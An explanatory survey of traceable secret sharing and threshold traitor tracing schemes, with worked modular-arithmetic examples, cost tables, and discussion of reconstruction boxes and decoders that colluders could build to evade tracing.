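At X = 2 this gives −4 + 14 + 1 = 11, and at X = 5 it gives −25 + 35 + 1 = 11, both of which are 0 modulo 11. The polynomial isn't zero at any other point. The tracer has found both leakers with six queries, and none of the box's six answers was the real secret.

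If fewer than t − 1 holders leaked, the box takes more than one share as input. The tracer fills the other slots with random shares, uses the same ones in both queries of a pair, calculates their effect on the weight, and divides it out. If the number of leakers is unknown, the tracer tries t − 1, then t − 2, and so on, until it finds a polynomial whose roots all belong to holders.

The real share at point 1 is 2, so the values 0 and 1 that the tracer fed the box there were both made up. A cautious seller would like the box to reject such inputs, but it can't detect them, because its two leaked points lie on a common parabola with any third point, and each of these parabolas gives a possible secret. Boneh and colleagues turn this into a proof. Builders with fewer than t shares have no information about the secret, so a box that works for the real secret must also work for a good part of the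 other possible secrets. The argument fails if the builders can test a reconstructed secret against something public. In the later *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal and colleagues find it easy to build boxes that escape the guarantees of all the previous schemes.

### Why the points must be random and secret

Most descriptions of Shamir sharing give the first holder point 1, the second point 2, and so on. Tracing would fail with such points when the box takes many shares, because the leakers could program it to reject any input that includes one of their own points. The box would still work for real buyers, who have other holders' shares, but a tracer would have to guess a set of points that avoids all the leakers. Suppose 30 of 100 holders leak and the threshold is 60, so the box needs another 30 shares. A random choice of 30 points would succeed about once in 530,000 tries. With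 ten times as many holders and leakers and ten times the threshold, the chance is below 10⁻⁵⁷.

Boneh and colleagues therefore give each holder a random point from a huge field, such as the integers modulo a 128-bit prime. A random point the tracer chooses then almost never matches a leaker's, and the box can't distinguish it from a real holder's point. Each share now consists of two numbers, the point and the value, so it is twice as large as the secret. If the secret is longer, shares can be less than twice its size, because the points may come from a smaller set as long as nobody can guess them.

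### When the box is sometimes wrong

People would still buy a box that gave the right answer only half the time, because they could try again. But a wrong answer gives the tracer a wrong value of h, and interpolating through even one wrong value gives a useless polynomial. If the box is right with probability ε, both answers of a pair are right with probability at least ε². For ε = 0.5, the tracer can count on only a quarter of its values being correct, and it can't tell which.

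The same problem arises in error correction. A Reed–Solomon code stores data as the values of a polynomial at many points, and a decoder has to recover the polynomial after some values have changed. When more than half are wrong, there may be no unique answer, but a list decoder can output a short list of every polynomial that fits enough of the points. The tracer uses an algorithm by Venkatesan Guruswami and Madhu Sudan, which finds all polynomials of degree f that agree with at least √(fN) of N points. It then factors each candidate and discards any candidate with a root that belongs to no holder. A wrong candidate is extremely unlikely to pass this test, because its roots would have to match honest holders' random points by chance.

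Boneh and colleagues set the number of rounds at

N = 16fλ/ε⁴

where λ is the security parameter, commonly 128, and each round takes two queries. The error rate counts so heavily because both answers in a pair have to be right and the decoder has to find the few good points among many bad ones. With two leakers, λ = 128 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 65,536 rounds, or 131,072 queries. If the box works only one time in ten, it gives about 41 million rounds.

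These figures are higher than they need to be. Around 16,000 of the 65,536 points should be correct, and the list decoder needs only 363. The proof uses the formula to satisfy two conditions, that N is at least 16f/ε⁴ and at least 8λ/ε². These come to 512 and 4,096 in the example, so 4,096 rounds would be enough. For the box that works one time in ten, 320,000 rounds would be enough. A computer can run that many queries on its own copy of the program, but this would be much harder if the sellers kept the program on their own server and charged for each answer.

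In *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) count two queries, which is correct for a single round but not for the whole procedure. They object that a box could destroy itself after one query, and this objection holds for either count. Anyone running a service could also notice two requests that differ in only one value.

### A scheme that needs one good answer

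The second scheme in the 2024 paper avoids pairs of queries. It builds on a method that G. R. Blakley published in the same year as Shamir's. In Blakley's scheme, the owner hides the secret as the first coordinate of a point in t-dimensional space and gives each holder a random hyperplane through that point. For a threshold of 3, the hyperplanes are ordinary planes. Two planes meet in a line, which does not determine the first coordinate, and three meet in a single point.

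The box outputs only the first coordinate of the point where its planes meet the ones that the tracer feeds it, because that coordinate is the secret. If it output the whole point, the tracer could identify every leaker with a single query of random planes, since the point would lie on every leaker's plane and almost certainly miss everyone else's.

Making the whole point the secret would not be safe, since every holder would know a plane that contains it. Boneh and colleagues instead split the secret point into t random points that add up to it, and give every holder one hyperplane through each of these. A small example shows how this works. Take a threshold of 2, so that the space is a plane and the hyperplanes are lines, and calculate modulo 11 again. The secret is (8, 5), which the owner splits into (3, 4) and (5, 1). Each holder gets a line through the first of these points and another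 line through the second. The lines through (3, 4) are:

- Anna: x + 2y = 0
- Ben: 2x + y = 10
- Clara: x + y = 7

Anna knows only that the secret is the sum of a point on one of her lines and a point on the other. Unless the lines are parallel, such sums can reach every point of the plane, so she can't rule any out. If she knew that the secret itself lay on a particular line, she could rule out 110 of the plane's 121 points, because each line has only 11.

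Now Anna sells a box. The tracer knows the second point, (5, 1), and feeds the box a share whose second line passes through it. The tracer makes up the share's first line, say x + 3y = 5. The box finds that this line meets Anna's at (1, 5), adds (5, 1), and outputs (6, 6). The tracer subtracts (5, 1) and gets (1, 5). This point is on Anna's line, because 1 + 2·5 = 11, which leaves 0. It is not on Ben's, where 2·1 + 5 = 7 instead of 10, nor on Clara's, where 1 + 5 = 6 instead of 7.

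If the box errs, the tracer tries again with new random lines until the number of holders on the resulting point equals the number of leakers. It makes at most 2λ/ε attempts, which is 512 for λ = 128 and ε = 0.5, though it would usually need about two. Because the tracer needs only one correct answer, Boneh and colleagues suggest this scheme for tracing a service that remembers earlier queries. However, Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, have since proved an impossibility result for boxes that keep state in a more general setting.

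A share written out in full contains t hyperplanes with t + 1 numbers each. Most of these numbers are random, so the owner can replace them with a short seed from which the holder's software regenerates them. The share is then only λ bits longer than the secret. But the secret has to fill t coordinates, each a number from a large field, so an owner sharing a short key with a high threshold would have to pad the key.

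### Evidence that the accuser can't make up

As described so far, the two tracers from 2024 can name leakers but can't prove that they leaked. A tracer with a list of every holder's point could frame any holder by claiming that their point was among the roots. All these schemes prevent this with a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse.

For Shamir sharing, the tracing key contains F(x) instead of x for each holder's point x, where F is the one-way function. After factoring h, the tracer applies F to each root and looks for the result in the tracing key. The roots are the evidence, and the judge checks them in the same way. To frame an honest holder, the tracer would have to reverse F to find their point. This is true even if all the other holders help, because they may be able to work out the whole polynomial together but still don't know at which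 point the honest holder's share lies.

The 2021 scheme treats the strings L the same way. The owner receives only the output of a one-way function on each string, and Bob signs that output. Without the signature, he could deny in court that the recorded value came from him. Goyal and colleagues argue that this probably makes some public system for checking signatures unavoidable.

The Blakley scheme needs a one-way function that preserves sums, because the tracer has to test whether a point lies on a plane it can't see. Exponentiation in a suitable group does this. The tracing key contains g raised to the power of each number that describes the plane. The tracer can check the plane's equation by multiplying these powers, but recovering the numbers would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. The evidence is the point the box revealed. Every holder's plane passes through the real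 first point from the dealing, so that point would incriminate everybody. The judge therefore also checks that the point in evidence misses the plane of at least one holder who isn't accused.

These proofs don't give an owner everything she would need in court. Boneh and colleagues protect the holders from a dishonest tracer, but they assume that somebody runs the dealing algorithm honestly. If Alice runs it herself, she sees every holder's point and can frame any of them. As they note, generic MPC can turn the dealing into a joint protocol, as in the 2021 scheme, so that she never sees the points. The holders would also have to sign their entries in the list, or Alice could replace an entry with one she knows how to open. Even then, the evidence proves only that a number stored on Bob's server has left it, and Bob may say that somebody broke in.

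The list must also stay hidden from the holders, as Hoffmann explains in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*. A box containing the values F(x) could apply F to every point it received and reject those that belong to no holder, including nearly all the tracer's test points. This secrecy requirement makes it awkward to use a program on a public blockchain as the judge, because the judge checks the evidence against the same list.

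### What the schemes cost

The tracer needs different knowledge in each scheme, and this decides whom the owner can ask to do the tracing:

| | Size of a share | Queries to the box | Leakers named | What the tracing key reveals about the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, 2021 | Quadratic, about 4 kilobytes for 16 bytes | Polynomial in λ and 1/ε | At least one, with limited probability | Everything |
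| Boneh and colleagues, simple tracer | Depends on the scheme | One per holder, for a perfect box | All | Everything |
| Boneh and colleagues, Shamir | Twice the secret | 2(f + 1) for a perfect box, otherwise 32fλ/ε⁴ | All | Nothing |
| Boneh and colleagues, Blakley | The secret plus λ bits | Until one succeeds, at most 2λ/ε | All | Enough to test a guess |

An owner who does her own tracing loses nothing if the tracing key reveals the secret, since she already knows it. But it matters what the key reveals if she gives it to an investigator. In the Shamir scheme, the tracing key is independent of the secret, so an investigator who colludes with t − 1 holders still learns nothing about it. But the investigator could help them build a box that evades tracing. In the Blakley scheme, the investigator can check whether a guess at the secret is correct. This is harmless if the secret is a random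 128-bit key, but dangerous if it is a password, which a computer might find by trying likely ones.

Comparing two answers also works outside Shamir's scheme. Hoffmann applies it to a scheme by Maurice Mignotte in which the secret is a large whole number and each share is the remainder after dividing it by the holder's own secret divisor. The tracer queries the box twice, changing only the remainder it supplies, and uses the answers to calculate a number that every leaker's divisor divides. It then searches the list of possible divisors for theirs. The list has to be short enough to search, so an accuser might hope to guess a holder's divisor. The evidence therefore includes a second random string of κ bits, where the list has 2^κ entries. The tracer can search for the divisor and the string separately in about 2^κ steps, while a forger has to guess both together, which takes about 2^(2κ).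 Some holders' shares can be given more weight than others' in this scheme, but t − 1 shares rule out some values of the secret, whereas t − 1 of Shamir's shares rule out none.

Running times are available for one later system, the prototype in *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025), which is based on a general tracing method from 2024. On ordinary hardware, tracing took about 0.23 seconds with 32 parties and 78 seconds with 256, for boxes that never make a mistake.

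## Which reconstruction boxes defeat tracing, and what do newer schemes repair?

Every tracer described so far works only if fewer than t holders leak. A group of t or more can recover the secret and leak that instead, which "perfectly hides their identity", as Boneh and colleagues put it. No scheme can remove this limit, because in secret sharing every group of t holders recovers the same secret.

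In the small example, five holders have shares at points 1 to 5, the threshold is 3 and the secret is 6. All ten possible groups of three recover 6, so a tracer given only this number can't tell which group leaked. If it sometimes accuses the holder at point 2, it must do so just as often when the leak came from points 1, 3 and 4. A tracer that never accuses an innocent holder can therefore never accuse the one at point 2 or, by the same argument, any of the other four. A better tracing key wouldn't help, because the owner fixes it before anyone colludes and it contains no information about who will.

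Using such a tracer's output as evidence would also be a problem, because Alice knows her own secret and could feed it to the tracer when nobody had leaked anything. If the result convinced a judge, she could frame a holder.

The one exception to this argument is when t equals n, as in additive sharing. Recovering the secret then takes every holder, so a leaked secret implicates them all. But it also implicates Alice and anyone who saw the secret when the holders last reassembled it with her permission. When t is smaller than n, tracing would require different groups to recover different versions of the secret, which is impossible for a password or a signing key. Tracing is more promising if the colluders keep the key to themselves and sell only its use.

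In *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing*, Qiao, Long and colleagues (2026) accept the same limit for secrets that are quantum states. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, but a large enough coalition can still reconstruct it and pass it on, which leaves nothing useful to trace.

A box may also contain no share at all. If the secret is a four-digit PIN, a program that prints four random digits is right once in 10,000 runs on average, and no tracer can link it to a holder. Boneh and colleagues allow for such guessing in their definition, so their guarantee is weak for secrets that are easy to guess.

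### Boxes that output something other than the secret

Even a coalition smaller than t can escape the 2024 tracers by selling a box that never reveals the secret. Suppose Alice shares a secret s and uses its hash H(s), an irreversibly scrambled string of fixed length, as the key to her Bitcoin. A thief would need only a box that outputs H(s), and Boneh and colleagues say that their definition guarantees nothing about such a box.

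The polynomial tracer compares two answers, and a hash leaves no usable relation between them. Much simpler functions also break the comparison. In the earlier example, with leakers at points 2 and 5, the tracer fed the box the values 0 and 1 at point 1 and got the answers 1 and 9. If the box had revealed only whether its result was odd, the tracer would have found no change. At point 3, where the answers were 8 and 3, it would have measured a change of 1 instead of the correct 6.

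Boneh's group reply that Alice decides what the secret is, so she can share the key itself instead of something from which she computes it. A box that outputs only a hash of the key is then of little use to a thief. But this conflicts with the same paper's advice to put the secret through a randomness extractor before using it. If Alice's real key is the extractor's output, a box that outputs only that value gives a thief the key.

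In theory, a tracer can handle a box that produces any information about H(s) if the hash function is treated as an oracle, a source that returns a random-looking value for each input and that everyone must consult to learn a hash. The box must then submit s to the oracle, so a tracer that observes its requests learns s and can treat the box like one that outputs the secret. In practice, the tracer would have to watch a program compute its hashes. That may be feasible with a copy of the program, unless the sellers have disguised the code, but not if the program runs on the sellers' own server. The 2021 scheme covers boxes that reveal only partial information, but its tracer needs the values that the leakers submitted.

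Some shared keys are meant to be used without ever being reassembled. For example, blockchains produce public random numbers with threshold verifiable unpredictable functions, in which servers hold Shamir shares of a key s. For each message, the servers jointly compute B^s, where B is a group element that depends on the message. Leakers could sell a box that takes the missing key shares and a message, and outputs B^s.

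A tracer then gets the answers only as exponents. It can subtract one from another by dividing the two powers, but it can't invert the difference or factor a polynomial, as the Shamir tracer must. The Blakley tracer would work because it needs only sums, but reconstruction in Blakley's scheme is too complicated for the servers to carry out on exponents. Boneh's group said a later paper would present a scheme that avoids both problems. A shared AI model poses a similar problem, because many buyers would need only its answers, not its weights.

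The quantum scheme of Qiao and colleagues depends even more on what the box outputs. Each share carries an encrypted tag, and the tracer decrypts the tags that the box outputs alongside the secret. Tracing therefore relies on the sellers leaving the tags in.

### Boxes that refuse the tracer's shares

The Shamir scheme keeps the holders' points secret so that a box can't refuse the leakers' own points. Boneh and colleagues prove that with public points and many holders, such refusals defeat every tracer, however it chooses its queries. They imagine a tracer that always gets a refusal, but wins if it ever picks a set of points that contains no leaker. Until a real tracer first picks such a set, it sees exactly the same refusals, so its chance of getting there is the same. The imaginary tracer learns nothing from its queries. One can therefore let it write down all Q of them first and draw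 the f leakers at random afterwards. The chance that a given query avoids them all is

C(n − (t − f), f) / C(n, f)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The tracer's overall chance is at most Q times this.

With ten holders, a threshold of six and three leakers, the formula gives 35/120, or 29%, so the tracer would need only a few extra attempts because of the refusals. In the earlier case of 1,000 holders and 300 leakers, the chance per query is below 10⁻⁵⁷, and the overall chance would still be below 10⁻³⁹ after a billion billion queries. Public points are therefore a serious weakness for large groups but a minor one for a handful of servers.

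About n² possible secret points are enough to prevent this if nobody has to prove anything to a judge. With a million possible points for the 1,000 holders, a random query would avoid all 300 leakers about 91% of the time. Proving an accusation to a judge requires a much larger set, because a dishonest accuser could otherwise guess a holder's point.

But a box can also check its own result. When the secret is a signing key, anyone who has it can compute the matching public key, which everybody knows. The sellers can therefore program the box to work out the secret, derive the public key from it, and output nothing unless that key matches the known one. Genuine buyers notice no difference. In the worked example of the Shamir tracer, none of the six answers was the secret, so this box would have output nothing every time. It would also defeat the Blakley tracer, whose made-up share led to a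 point that wasn't the secret.

The sellers don't need a public key if the buyer has an extra share. The sellers at points 2 and 5 need only one more share to work out the secret, but they can build a box that asks for two. It calculates the secret once with each and answers only if the results agree. A buyer with the real shares at points 1 and 3 gets 6 both times. A tracer that enters the value 0 at both points gets no answer, because the box calculates 1 from the first and 8 from the second. With a 128-bit prime in place of 11, results from made-up shares would almost never agree. The buyer needs one share more than the threshold requires, but the box protects the sellers from tracers that make up their shares.

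Neither of these boxes contradicts the 2024 theorems, which are about boxes that take exactly the missing number of shares and whose builders know nothing about the secret except their own shares.

### Boxes that work only with certain holders' shares

In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal and colleagues respond to boxes outside the earlier guarantees by changing the definition of a working box. As Farràs and Guiot describe the new definition, a box comes with a label that lists certain holders. The box only has to tell two secrets apart when it receives those holders' shares, and it may reject all other shares. The box that compares two results would have the label {1, 3}. A box that checks a public key could also qualify, since it produces an output for one secret and none for the other.

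Labels are also necessary when the reconstruction rule is more complicated than a required number of shares. If 100 holders are split into fifty pairs, and recovering the secret takes both shares from a pair, a box built from Anna's share works with the share of her partner, Ben, and with none of the other 98. A definition limited to boxes that usually work with a random holder's share would exclude it. It would also exclude every other box built from a single leaker's share, so a scheme could be called traceable without ever tracing anyone. Goyal's group say that natural adaptations of the older definitions become vacuous in this way for general rules. With a label, Anna's box counts as working because it works with Ben's share.

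Goyal's group find that tracing is possible if leakers are barred from the label of their own box, and prove that it is impossible in their model if leakers are allowed on it. One difficulty is that when Bob is both a leaker and on the label, his share can serve as a password. The box contains a copy of his share and outputs nothing unless it receives exactly that share. A buyer who has obtained Bob's share can use the box, but Alice probably can't, because schemes with non-imputability try to ensure that she never learns it.

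The paper has two constructions, and both work for any rule that a monotone circuit can express. Such a rule combines conditions with "and" and "or", as in "two directors, or one director and three engineers", so adding people to an authorised group never removes its authority. One construction needs only one-way functions. The other also needs indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two with the same behaviour are impossible to tell apart. The second construction handles the case where no leaker is on the label, and the paper leaves open whether weaker assumptions would be enough.

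Farràs and Guiot addressed this in 2026 with a scheme whose security is information-theoretic, like the secrecy of Shamir's shares, so it doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve.

An earlier paper by Farràs and Guiot, *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (2025), takes a different approach to general rules. Its scheme keeps the unlabelled box from 2024 and hides the rule from the holders, so nobody knows which groups can reconstruct the secret. It also uses anonymous secret sharing, in which a share doesn't reveal whose it is. The random points in the Shamir scheme serve the same purpose, since a box can't reject particular holders' shares if it can't identify them. The 2025 scheme is also information-theoretic.

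The rule is hard to hide in a real organisation, where people usually have to know whom to call when the owner wants the secret back. In their 2026 paper, Farràs and Guiot therefore add a compromise between the hidden rule and the labelled box, called hidden mildly strong traceability. They consider this compromise relevant in practice and give an information-theoretic scheme for it. For an owner who uses a plain threshold and a few servers, these papers are mainly useful for showing which boxes the simpler schemes fail to trace.

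### Boxes that remember

Baghery and colleagues object that a reconstruction box could destroy itself after one query. The objection has force because such a box is worth almost as much as one that lasts. A pirate television decoder has to keep working for months, but a secret doesn't change, so the buyer of a reconstruction box needs only one correct answer.

If the box is an ordinary program, the tracer can copy it before the first query and use a fresh copy for each query, so no copy has a record of earlier queries. Memory becomes a problem when the sellers run the box as a service or put it in a device that nobody can copy. Such a box would soon detect the Shamir tracer from its paired queries. Boneh and colleagues regard their Blakley tracer as the solution, since it needs only one good answer and its made-up share looks like a real one.

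They make this claim in their paper's closing discussion, without defining a stateful box or proving a theorem. It's plausible for a service that always answers its first query correctly. For less reliable boxes, their proof lets the tracer try up to 2λ/ε times and assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. A service with memory can break this assumption. If it answers the first query from only half of its new customers and then blocks every customer, the tracer has a one-in-two chance of success, however many times it tries.

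A service can also withhold the secret until two different shares, submitted one at a time, have led to the same result. This is the box that compares two results, but with memory in place of a second input. A buyer with two genuine shares gets the secret. The tracer would need two different made-up shares that lead to the same result, so its planes would have to meet the leakers' planes at the same point both times. It doesn't know such a point, because it was relying on the service's answer to find one.

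The impossibility result by Farràs and Guiot for boxes that keep state doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2024 claim. It rules out a scheme that traces every such box, but a scheme could still trace some of them, such as those that reliably answer the first query. The Blakley tracer may well work on these, but it isn't a general solution for stateful services. An owner who finds such a service should choose her first query knowing that it may be her only one.

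### Who can check an accusation?

Holders also have reasons to distrust the owner. She might deal inconsistent shares, by accident or on purpose, and they would find out only when they failed to recover the secret. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. In Paul Feldman's version, the owner applies a one-way function to each coefficient of her polynomial and publishes the results, and every holder can check their share against them.

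Verifiability complicates tracing because the numbers published in Feldman's scheme include one computed from the secret, and a box can use it to test its results, just as it could use a public key. Boneh and colleagues say their schemes can't support verifiability because their tracers have to feed the box invalid shares.

Baghery and colleagues avoid this problem by not using a box. In their schemes, each holder adds a random value to their share, and the owner sees only a commitment to that value, which fixes it without revealing it. A share is twice as large as the secret in the version based on Feldman's scheme, and three times as large in a version based on Torben Pedersen's scheme, which also protects secrets that are easy to guess. The holders' points can stay public, which makes the schemes easier to combine with other protocols. Reconstruction outputs the valid shares, or proofs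 about them, even when too few holders take part. The tracer reads the names from this output, and a judge can check them.

Baghery's group argue that nobody will buy a share without checking its proof, and that the proof identifies the seller. This is convincing if the buyer wants to use the share in an application that demands such proofs. But a buyer who only wants the secret needs just the ordinary Shamir part of each share, and can test the result against the published numbers. The holders can sell that part and withhold their random values. The schemes therefore identify participants in an official reconstruction, but do much less against colluders who pool their shares in private.

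TSS-PV, by contrast, keeps the reconstruction box. A box with access to the public record of the dealing can reject the tracer's dummy shares because they don't appear in it. Luong and colleagues call this conflict between checking and tracing the "Provenance Paradox". TSS-PV addresses it by creating the dummy shares during the dealing and entering them in the record with the real ones, so a box built later can't tell which entries are dummies.

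Anyone can then check that the shares were dealt correctly, even if the owner and the holders are all dishonest, and a dishonest owner can't frame an honest holder. Tracing works only if the owner dealt the shares honestly and the box never makes a mistake. The second condition is a considerable restriction, since sellers could add a few deliberate errors without making the box much less useful to their customers.

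The prototype's running times, measured on ordinary hardware, are:

| | 32 parties | 256 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the dealing | about 14 milliseconds | about 107 milliseconds |
| Tracing a box | about 0.23 seconds | about 78 seconds |
| Checking an accusation | about 0.13 seconds | about 26 seconds |

With eight times as many parties, checking the dealing takes about eight times as long, but tracing takes about 340 times as long. Luong's group describe tracing's running time as quadratic, which would suggest a factor of 64. Still, a minute or two is little time in a legal dispute, so tracing time is not a reason to reject the scheme for a few dozen servers or fewer.

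In the 2024 schemes, the tracer and the judge both need keys that must stay hidden from the holders. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) removes both keys from versions of the Shamir and Blakley schemes. A threshold number of holders trace the box together, and anyone can check the resulting accusation, so a program on a public blockchain could act as the judge.

The drawback is that tracing now depends on the other share holders, and possibly on the suspects themselves. Suppose there are 100 holders, and tracing and reconstruction each need 60 of them. If 30 leaked, the other 70 can trace the box without their help. If 50 leaked, they cannot recover the secret by themselves, but the remaining 50 are too few to trace them. If the threshold were 50 or less, a coalition too small to recover the secret could not block tracing by refusing to take part, provided that everyone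 else cooperated.

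## What can be traced once a full threshold has colluded?

Nobody can trace t holders who hand over a reconstructed password, but holders who share a decryption key are easier to catch if their buyer wants to read future messages. They have to sell a decoder that works on new ciphertexts, and an investigator who obtains it can test it with ciphertexts she designs to find out whose keys it uses. Each holder can also have a personal key, because a threshold decryption scheme must let any t holders recover the same message, but different groups can do so with different keys.

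Boneh and colleagues introduced threshold traitor tracing in 2024. It helps only against colluders who sell the ability to decrypt. If the buyer wants one particular message, the colluders can decrypt it and pass on the text, which identifies them no better than a password would.

The main application proposed for this kind of tracing is the encrypted mempool of a blockchain. A mempool holds transactions waiting to be processed, and anyone who can read them can profit by trading ahead of them. Some blockchain projects therefore let users encrypt their transactions and share the decryption key among the validators, the computers that approve new blocks. In several designs, a validator releases its part of the decryption when it signs a block, so two thirds of the validators can decrypt. A trader could bribe that many validators to build a decoder. They would risk nothing without tracing, but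 if the decoder could be traced, the blockchain could confiscate the deposits of those identified.

### What the tracer has to achieve

In these schemes, each ciphertext carries a session key, a fresh random key that encrypts the message. A decoder is tested by giving it a ciphertext and either the real session key or a random one, and checking whether it can tell which key it received. A useless decoder is right half the time. Boneh and colleagues count a decoder as working if it is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so their definition includes decoders that reveal only partial information about a message, such as whether a bid is above a certain amount.

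The tracer has black-box access to the decoder and must meet two conditions, apart from a negligible chance of error:

- if the decoder works, the tracer names at least one holder, and everyone it names is a colluder;
- the tracer never names an innocent holder, however many of the others collude.

Secrecy needs a separate proof. A faulty scheme that let any three holders decrypt when it should take five could still be perfectly traceable.

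The definition includes no judge. The tracer outputs names without evidence, and the scheme relies on a trusted dealer who creates everyone's keys. As with reconstruction boxes, an owner who deals the keys herself could therefore frame Bob.

### Keys with two sides

An owner can't simply share a decryption key with Shamir's method, because any t holders could then compute everyone else's share. Traceable keys have to stay independent of one another even after more than t of them have leaked.

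Boneh's group started from the traitor tracing schemes that give each user one of two keys for every position of a fingerprinting code. They could not simply replace the encryption in these schemes with threshold encryption. Each ciphertext has two halves, and some holders would partially decrypt the left half and others the right, so their partial decryptions could not be combined.

Their solution, bipartite threshold encryption, has to meet two requirements that seem to conflict. Any t holders must be able to decrypt, whatever their mix of left and right keys. But holders with only left keys must not be able to tell when the right half is wrong, and vice versa.

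The earlier small example, with secret 6, threshold 3 and prime 11, shows how this is possible. The holders at points 1, 2 and 3 have the Shamir shares 2, 6 and 7, but the dealer doesn't give them out directly. The dealer picks two secret numbers, say 2 for the left side and 3 for the right, and divides each share by one or the other. To encrypt, the sender picks a random number, say 5. The left half of the ciphertext is 2·5 = 10, the right half is 3·5 = 15, which leaves 4, and the session key is 6·5 = 30, which leaves 8. A holder multiplies their key by the matching half:

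| Point | Share | Left key | Right key | Left key × 10 | Right key × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Both sides equal the holder's share times 5. Interpolating at points 1, 2 and 3 multiplies the values there by 3, −3 and 1, so any mixture of keys gives 3·10 − 3·8 + 2 = 8, the session key.

In the real scheme these numbers appear only as exponents. The sender knows g², g³ and g⁶ from the public key and raises them to the power 5, without learning the dealer's secret numbers. Security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that someone who sees gᵃ and gᵇ can't tell gᵃᵇ from a random group element.

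Now suppose the tracer replaces the right half, 4, with 7. Colluders who hold only left keys still get the session key and can't tell that anything has changed. But a holder at point 2 with a right key gets 14, which leaves 3 instead of 8.

The colluders can still combine their keys. Three left keys give 3·1 − 3·3 + 9 = 3, and this single number turns any left half into the session key. In an ordinary threshold scheme, colluders could sell a master key like this without being traced. Here the key doesn't work on the right half, so the tracer learns that the sellers had left keys.

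### Laying the code over the keys

A single left or right key says little about who leaked it, so the dealer repeats the construction for every position of a fingerprinting code and gives each holder the left or right key at each position according to their codeword. The sender picks a position at random for each message. The tracer then tests the decoder at every position with three kinds of ciphertext. If the decoder works at that position, it should respond like this:

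| Ciphertext | Colluders have only left keys | Colluders have only right keys |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves match the session key | Accepts the key | Accepts the key |
| Only the left half matches | Accepts the key | Rejects the key |
| Neither half matches | Rejects the key | Rejects the key |

The tracer sends each kind of query λ² times and counts how often the decoder accepts. If the second count differs from the third by at least λ^1.5, it records a 0 for "left". Otherwise, if the second differs from the first by that much, it records a 1 for "right". If neither difference is large enough, it records a question mark, since a decoder may not work at some positions. For λ = 128, this means 16,384 queries of each kind and a required difference of 1,448. The recorded symbols form a pirate codeword, which the fingerprinting code's tracing method links to a colluder. Colluders with both kinds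 of key at a position can influence which symbol is recorded, but fingerprinting codes already allow for this.

Tracing a codeword that contains question marks requires a robust code, which still works when part of the codeword is missing. In the best construction that Boneh and colleagues cite, the code's length grows roughly with n²·log³n, because any number of the n holders may collude. The length also depends on how unreliable a decoder the owner wants to be able to trace, so she has to decide this in advance. Boneh and colleagues mention a general method by Zhandry that removes this restriction.

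For ten holders, all of whom may collude, and an error probability of one in a thousand, Tardos's original formula gives a code length of 100·10²·10 = 100,000 positions, and a robust code needs more. With 32 bytes per number, each holder would store 3.2 megabytes of keys. The public key, with three group elements per position, would take 9.6 megabytes, but a ciphertext needs only two group elements and the position number. The tracer would make about 4.9 billion queries, which would take a single processor core 57 days at a millisecond each, though many cores could share the work.

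A second version uses pairings to shrink the public key to three group elements in total, but its ciphertexts contain four group elements instead of two. The holders' keys are long in both versions. Boneh's group consider this acceptable for a mempool, where the blockchain has to store every ciphertext but the validators keep their own keys.

Like most earlier tracers, this one needs a decoder without memory, so colluders could defeat it by running an anonymous decryption service instead. The 2024 paper points out that the operators of such a service read each message before the customer does. They could trade on it themselves and cut the customer off, so a buyer who wants to profit from secret bids or transactions may insist on a program, though a buyer who doesn't mind the operators reading the messages has no such reason to.

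### Senders can make malformed ciphertexts too

Tracing depends on ciphertexts whose halves don't match, and anyone can make one. In the example, after the right half changes from 4 to 7, three holders with left keys still compute the session key 8. If the holder at point 2 has a right key instead, they get 3·10 − 3·3 + 2 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the content of the message depends on who decrypts it. Bhattacharyya, Bormet and colleagues show in *CCA-Secure Traceable Threshold (ID-based) Encryption and Application* that the 2024 schemes are open to this attack and to a second one. In the second, a dishonest validator can alter somebody's encrypted transaction without reading it, submit the altered version as a new transaction, and learn about the original when the holders decrypt the copy early.

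Each ciphertext includes a proof that its two halves belong together. A decoder could also check this proof and reject the tracer's ciphertexts, so the tracing key includes a trapdoor for forging it. The guarantee that all groups get the same result when they decrypt a ciphertext therefore doesn't hold against the tracer.

The trapdoor would not be safe against altered copies of a ciphertext, because messages have to stay secret even from a dishonest tracer. To prevent this attack, the sender signs each ciphertext with a key used only once and ties the encryption to that key. An attacker who alters the ciphertext can't produce a matching signature, but the tracer can still sign malformed ciphertexts it makes itself. One version of the scheme has two group elements per ciphertext and a public key that grows with n². The other has a constant-size public key but twelve group elements per ciphertext.

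### Tracing without a secret key or a dealer

Tardos's code has a secret tracing key, because colluders who knew the probabilities behind the code could choose their mixture to avoid being traced. Everyone must then trust the party with the key, in a system meant to avoid trusting any single party. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025) uses codes that have no secret. The codewords are written in a larger alphabet, and anyone can carry out the tracing by finding the holder whose word is closest to the pirate word. *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2026), the slides of a conference talk, gives an example in which two colluders mix "nathan" and "audience" into the pirate word "nadiance". It agrees with "nathan" in four places and with "audience" in five, so the tracer would accuse the holder of "audience".

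Each position now needs one key per letter instead of a left and a right key, and the ciphertext needs one part per letter. The tracer randomises the parts one by one, starting from the last letter. When the decoder's success rate drops, the letter that has just become unreadable must belong to one of the colluders.

The alphabet has to be large. *Lattice-based Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability*, by Canard, Papon and Phan, gives a formula under which a ciphertext would have roughly a hundred parts for ten colluders among a hundred holders. The proof also requires the decoder to fail at fewer than one in f + 1 positions, where f is the number of colluders, so the limit for ten colluders is one in eleven. Sellers could escape the guarantee by programming their decoder to ignore every tenth position, and a buyer might well accept losing a tenth of the messages. The 2024 schemes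 allow many more failures.

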